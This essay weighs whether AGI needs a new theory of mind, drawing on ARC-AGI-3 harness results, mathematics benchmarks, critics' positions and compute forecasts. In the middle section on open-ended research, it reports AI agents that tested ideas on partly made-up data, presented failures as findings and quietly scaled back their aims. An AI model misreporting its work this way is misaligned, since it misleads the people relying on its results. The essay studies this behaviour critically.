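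The design of the games is based partly on psychology. They avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and assume only what developmental psychologists call "core knowledge". This is much the same early grasp of objects, physics and goals that Lake and colleagues had found mostly missing from neural networks.

When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Ten members of the public had tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation had written in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that success would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. ARC Prize (2025) had also said in its review of that year's contest that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

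In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what it has done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
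| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses it when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of these two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

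Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that they come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The remaining 37 points came from a better way of keeping track of earlier work. A critic could reasonably have called memory over a long task a missing idea, and engineers supplied enough of it for these games without a theory of human memory. This memory is limited, though, because nothing Astra learns in a game changes its parameters, so it doesn't get better at the next one.

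Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could win, but now says this is true only of brute-force methods. Ten years earlier, DeepMind's system still played Frostbite badly after 924 hours of practice.

This measure counts only experience within the game and leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice used to train Astra beforehand, so it doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person over a lifetime. Astra was also much more expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid people less than $18 for each game they completed.

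There are two other reasons for caution. First, the foundation believes that companies, deliberately or not, trained earlier models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' private code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such training harder, but the foundation doesn't say whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. Second, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

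The result's implications for the theory requirement depend partly on how OpenAI built Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment. The company may have used important ideas that it has not published, so nobody can conclude that more compute alone was enough. But OpenAI does not credit a new account of how minds work, and philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists did not agree on one between March and September.

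### Problems with checkable answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it came out in July 2025, the best systems solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI reports that Astra solves 98%. The benchmark measures how well a system solves very hard problems chosen by someone who already knows the answers, but not whether it can find questions worth asking.

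In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argued that current models cannot solve "insight problems", which can be solved only by looking at them in a new way. He gives the example of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Roitblat thought that models could repeat such insights from the web but could not have one about a problem that nobody had solved. Mathematics is a good place to test this claim.

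That prediction now looks wrong. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists other work by AI systems, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Some of the listed results are only candidates, and mathematicians may find mistakes in them. But one correct proof of an open problem is enough to refute the claim that models can only report solutions people have already written down. Such a proof counts even if it came from a vast search rather than from insight, as with chess programs.

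The ARC Prize Foundation argued in the spring that reasoning models can automate work in any field that meets two conditions. The model must already have enough knowledge of the field, and there must be an exact way to check whether its answers are right. Mathematics meets both, because computers can check formal proofs. Go also met the second condition, and AlphaGo Zero could teach itself the game because a computer could score every match.

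Performance is less even outside such problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, points out that Astra came last on a broad exam of expert knowledge in OpenAI's own tables. Astra scored 100% on a test of breaking into software, but only 39% on a version that left out vulnerabilities from the historical record. Critics would predict such a drop if models rely heavily on problems they have seen. The drop is also a reason not to read too much into any single score of 99%.

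Companies still test models on easy questions too. In November 2026 Google published 544 elementary prompts, such as one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The aim, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, is to measure whether a model gets such things right every time. Google says that models made significant progress on the test in the preceding six months, but LSDI's *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026) cautions that this is a company's own benchmark, not an independent evaluation. Unreliability on easy tasks limits what people can delegate to a machine, but because models are steadily improving, it looks more like an engineering problem than a sign of a missing theory.

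### Research that no computer can score

Roitblat's better argument is that people do the difficult part when a language model solves a problem. He lists 17 things they contribute, including the training data, the network design, the choice of problem and the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of parameters. If he is right, a system that had to choose its own hypotheses and decide what would count as evidence should do much worse than one with a fixed target.

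For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two groups of researchers who had written papers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. They gave an agent the central question of each paper. The researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

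The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. It did all the engineering without human help. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches close to those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small data sets, some of them made up, and reported the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Over dozens of rounds, automated reviewers judged the papers not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with time to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments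 with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS reviewed the same submissions twice, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. But borderline decisions explain most of that, and these papers were far from borderline. A more serious limit is that the experiments used models from before Astra. Given what happened to ARC-AGI-3 in six months, it would be rash to treat the result as permanent.

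Reviewers gave one paper 3 out of 4 for originality and the other 2, and neither paper got a higher mark for any other aspect of its content. This is some evidence against the view that creativity is the main thing machines lack, although the reviewers thought that both papers built mostly on earlier work. The agents' worst failures were of judgement. They didn't recognise when a result was too weak to matter or when to start again.

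A theory might help fix that, but it may not be necessary. Philosophers of science have long tried to say what makes research good, and if engineers could turn their answer into a score, a program could practise against it. This is perhaps the most plausible contribution philosophy could make. Experienced scientists, though, judge research tolerably well without agreeing on a philosophy of science. Companies could collect their judgements and train on them, as earlier researchers trained networks on photographs whose contents people could recognise but not define. Good judgements about research are expensive to collect because the outcome may take years, which is Cotra's problem of the long horizon again.

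### What the critics think is missing

In a March 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 experts, and 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the report.

The question was worded more narrowly than people often suggest when they cite this figure as a verdict against current AI. Someone who expected AGI from today's networks plus one good engineering idea should have answered "unlikely", and so should someone who thought neuroscience had to come first. The survey also came before Astra and most of the other results above. It supports the common view that the singularity requires better software, but gives little evidence about where that software must come from.

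In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton, one of the best-known critics, said that language models lack goals and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. He wants systems that keep learning from experience. He also said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, which gives the study of animals a larger role than *The Bitter Lesson* might suggest.

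Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, had been one of the strongest believers in scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He said that models generalise worse than people, learning far less from the same amount of experience. He thought emotions might help to explain the gap, and described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Emotions may tell people early on whether they are heading in a good direction, and Sutskever suspected that machines need some equivalent. The agents that pressed on with hopeless papers would be a good example of machines that lack one. He expected a machine that learns like a person within 5 to 20 years.

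Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world. He has supported this with a simple calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He wants systems that learn to predict what happens in the world and use the predictions to plan. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next, and people born blind become just as intelligent. But it may well explain why AI has got further with mathematics than with housework.

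Gary Marcus still wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world. A small experiment gives this approach some support. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and is based partly on principles from cognitive science. It solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the test, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it did better than either would alone. The work is self-published and 13% is a low score, but the result shows that ideas about thinking can replace a great deal of computation, at least on small problems.

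Chollet also favours combining deep learning with programs that write other programs. In a 2024 podcast, recalled in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years because language models drew money away from other approaches. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his later argument that intelligence lies in adapting to new problems, not in a large stock of memorised skills. He has since changed his mind on some of this. The foundation's 2026 paper, which lists him as benchmark designer, accepts that reasoning models can deal with some novelty. In April it still described their reasoning as dependent on knowledge of the field in question. That claim is harder to maintain now that Astra has learned dozens of unfamiliar games.

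In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett grants that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He thinks the obstacles now are the amounts of data and energy that learning takes, and that better principles would reduce both. On this view, scaling without the missing idea would take more resources than anyone can supply. That is easier to defend than the claim that no amount of computation would be enough.

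These critics disagree about what is missing, which should lower confidence in each proposal. They agree more on what to do about it. Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have all started companies to build what they think is missing, and none of the three is waiting for advances in philosophy. Sutton and Sutskever look to animals and brains for hints, but neither says that a finished theory of mind must come first. Deutsch is unusual among prominent critics in asking for one.

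Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer and a less prominent critic, comes closer to the Engadget position. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to set out 23 constraints on general intelligence. He argues that no single advance in design can satisfy them, because each constraint belongs to its own level of description and nobody can translate one level into another. He takes this idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Money is a standard example, because it can be coins, paper or database entries, so no physical description covers all of it. But this weakens the case for the theory requirement. If many different arrangements can count as money, people can create it without knowing any economics, and they did so thousands of years before economics existed. A machine might likewise meet a constraint that only a lawyer could describe, even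 if its builders had never heard of it.

### The case that current methods will do

People who expect current methods to suffice rarely mean that nothing new will be needed. They expect a steady supply of improvements like the ones that produced reasoning models, and lots more compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware per dollar improves 1.5 times a year, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together that makes

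1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

which they round down to 10. If it continued for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a given task to fall at least fourfold a year. A result that takes $1 billion of computing today would then cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

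This is a good answer to Bennett, because it gives a rough estimate of how long "eventually" might be. But it doesn't help with an ability that current methods would never reach. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by treating new paradigms as a separate path to superintelligence, alongside scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems and self-improvement. They consider it possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

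People who think the strongest systems need no new idea argue mainly from recent failures to find a limit. Not long ago, mathematics, exploring an unfamiliar game and planning towards an unstated goal all looked like plausible gaps. Past success doesn't prove that the next gap will close too, but critics who name a new gap each time one closes need to explain why the new one is different. The strongest candidates are now lifelong learning and research judgement, and nobody has shown that they resemble the gaps that closed.

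Sutskever became less confident in scaling, but forecasts as a whole have moved towards earlier dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a large survey of AI researchers put the median date for machines that outperform people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey one year before. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. The report, which language models drafted and researchers at the RAND Corporation checked, also finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, so better definitions will not end the dispute.

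### Whether AI can find the idea itself

If an idea is missing, AI might supply it. The reply to critics who say that people must first understand something new is that machines already do part of the research, their share is growing, and they may find the missing idea before people do. That would provide the new understanding without waiting for slow academic fields. The order of events would also matter less, since a machine somewhat below human level could help build the first one above it.

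In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far. By the company's own measure, its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose that the 26% had previously taken 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none. The remaining work still takes 74% as long as before, so the whole speeds up by a factor of

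1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over half of the work completely. This is only a rough guide, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time. Waiting for computers to run experiments would reduce the gain further, by an amount that the production functions in the previous section show. AI could therefore take over a quarter of the work without causing anything that looks like an explosion.

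Which quarter it is matters more to whether the systems lack an idea. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents have done better than people on a fixed measure, such as how quickly a small language model can be trained. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped its researchers train a smaller model, saving them several weeks. This work is valuable, and agents did this kind of work well even in the two failed papers. Thinking of a new paradigm is more like the part they did badly.

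How much that matters depends on how progress happens. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in efficiency largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If so, agents that are good at engineering could advance the field a great deal. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the gain they could explain to the switch to transformers. If the next step needs another idea of that size, faster engineering will help people test candidates, but somebody still has to propose the right one and recognise that it works. Agents can easily propose many ideas, and a good automatic test would help greatly in recognising the right one. Such a test may be possible for a change in how machines learn, because researchers can measure how much data a new method needs. That makes Sutskever's gap a better target for automated research than the lack of judgement.

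No AI system is yet publicly known to have produced a new paradigm for AI, so the argument is still a forecast. But it has much better evidence behind it than in 2012, when Deutsch and Goertzel agreed that nobody had come close to AGI.

### What the sciences of mind do now

Meanwhile, psychology and neuroscience have served a different purpose by helping people define what they are trying to build and inspect what they have built.

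*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, scores AI systems on ten equally weighted domains. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together among people. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but its results were very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. On reasoning about new problems it got 7 points out of 10, up from zero for GPT-4. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

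That zero is useful because Sutton identifies the same gap by a completely different route. The total is harder to interpret. Roitblat objects that tests of human intelligence work because certain abilities go together in people, and they may not in machines. A child's vocabulary is evidence of how well the child learns, whereas a model's designers decide its vocabulary. The equal weights are also a choice rather than a finding. A machine with no hearing and no long-term memory would lose a fifth of the marks but might still transform chemistry.

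Neuroscience has started to help researchers inspect AI systems. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a structure inside a language model that resembles a global workspace, the network that broadcasts information in workspace theory. Butlin and colleagues had included features of a workspace among their indicators of consciousness, but the finding is interesting whether or not the model experiences anything.

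As with other research on what happens inside chatbots, this understanding came after engineers had built the model. Researchers used the theory to decide what to look for and to name what they found, but nobody had used it to build the model. Case and Danger, by contrast, drew on workspace theory to design AlexNot, which was far cheaper to run than the trained model but far less capable.

The finding is even compatible with the theory being right about intelligence. Perhaps any system that reasons well needs something like a workspace, and training produces one because it improves the model's predictions. In that case, people could build such a system without knowing that it needs a workspace.

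It is still uncertain how closely the two structures correspond, partly because the Cogitate Consortium's experiments contradicted some of workspace theory's predictions about the brain. Researchers can record every number inside a language model and change any of them to see what happens, which they cannot do with a living brain. They may therefore understand the artificial workspace before they settle whether people have one.
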